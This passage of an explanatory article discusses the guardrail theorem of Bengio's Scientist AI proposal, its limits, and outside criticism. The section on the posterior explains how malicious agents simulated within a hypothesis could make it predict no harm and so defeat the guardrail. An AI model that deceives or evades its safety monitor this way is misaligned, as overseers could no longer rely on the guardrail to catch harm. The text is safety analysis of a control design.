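Appendix A of the paper gives a simpler result for readers who doubt the argument about C_bad. Suppose the dataset stays fixed while the computing power used for training grows without limit. If Q approaches P_n, the system with its guardrail approaches one that uses P_n itself, so:

limit of a(Q) = a(P_n) ≤ A_safe

This result requires only that Q approaches P_n and that the guardrail is adequate for P_n, with no assumption about how rare dangerous predictors are. But every real training run stops before the limit, and the result doesn't specify how close Q must get to P_n. Theorem 5.26 is meant to cover the steps before the limit, when Q might pass through a dangerous stage.

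The assumption that Q approaches P_n also covers only the questions people are likely to ask. Bengio and colleagues assume that the probability of a noticeable error on such a question goes to zero. They accept that after any finite amount of training, Q may still be confidently wrong about rare questions, which could include the critical ones.

### When the posterior itself is wrong

Under the theorem, whether a predictor is dangerous depends on P_n, not the real world. Suppose two medicines are poisonous together, but nothing in the dataset suggests it. P_n may then give their combination a low risk. A predictor that matches P_n would recommend the combination and still count as safe under the theorem. More computing power would bring Q closer to the same mistake. The analysis leaves open whether the data contain enough information about a given hazard, and it excludes cases in which somebody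 has designed the prior or chosen the data to steer the predictions.

Agents inside a hypothesis could have a similar effect, as in Christiano's argument about the universal prior. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that a theory with a hidden agent needs extra instructions, which lower its weight. They add that planning would use computing power that the network needs for prediction. The first reply works against an agent added to the true theory, but not against Christiano's simulated universes, which might have shorter programs than the true theory. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

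The 2026 paper adds that P_n can describe malicious agents without being one. If a hypothesis about such agents came to dominate, people could discover it by asking Q to explain the data. The hypothesis would also predict the harm the agents intended, so the guardrail would withhold the answer. But the guardrail may fail, because agents who control what their hypothesis predicts could make it predict no harm. P_n would then underestimate the harm, and a predictor that matched P_n would not count as dangerous. People would have to rely on inspecting Q's explanations.

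### Other limits and outside criticism

An honest predictor can still be misused. Someone planning a fraud could ask which version of the plan was most likely to succeed, and the guardrail would withhold the answer only if H covered that kind of harm. Bengio and colleagues exclude from the theorem misuse, isolated honest mistakes, and deployments in which several predictors affect each other, as the two newspapers' oracles did.

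*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* objects that the design would suffer the same alignment failures as AI agents, and that the method falls short in theory and in practice. It also questions whether a system could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design partly answers this question by including the predictor's published answers among the things Q can reason about, so Q can forecast the effects of its own answers.

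Another objection is that a useful system must search for information, run experiments and use tools, so a pure predictor would lose out to agents. Proponents of the Scientist AI reply that the scaffold can do these things while Q only predicts. But the theorem doesn't cover an agent built this way. A scaffold that generated plans and chose the one Q thought most likely to succeed would be searching over actions, as AIXI does, and its safety would depend on the goal and guardrail people gave it. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges this limit and describes such agents as a subject of LawZero's current research.

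The 2026 paper reports no experiments, but it proposes some. One is to check whether a predictor gives consistent answers when researchers reword a question, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone claimed X". Another is to further train an existing language model on the converted data and compare its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models. According to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, Canada is contributing 150 million Canadian dollars to a larger attempt, the Scientist AI project, and Germany has promised 100 million euros.
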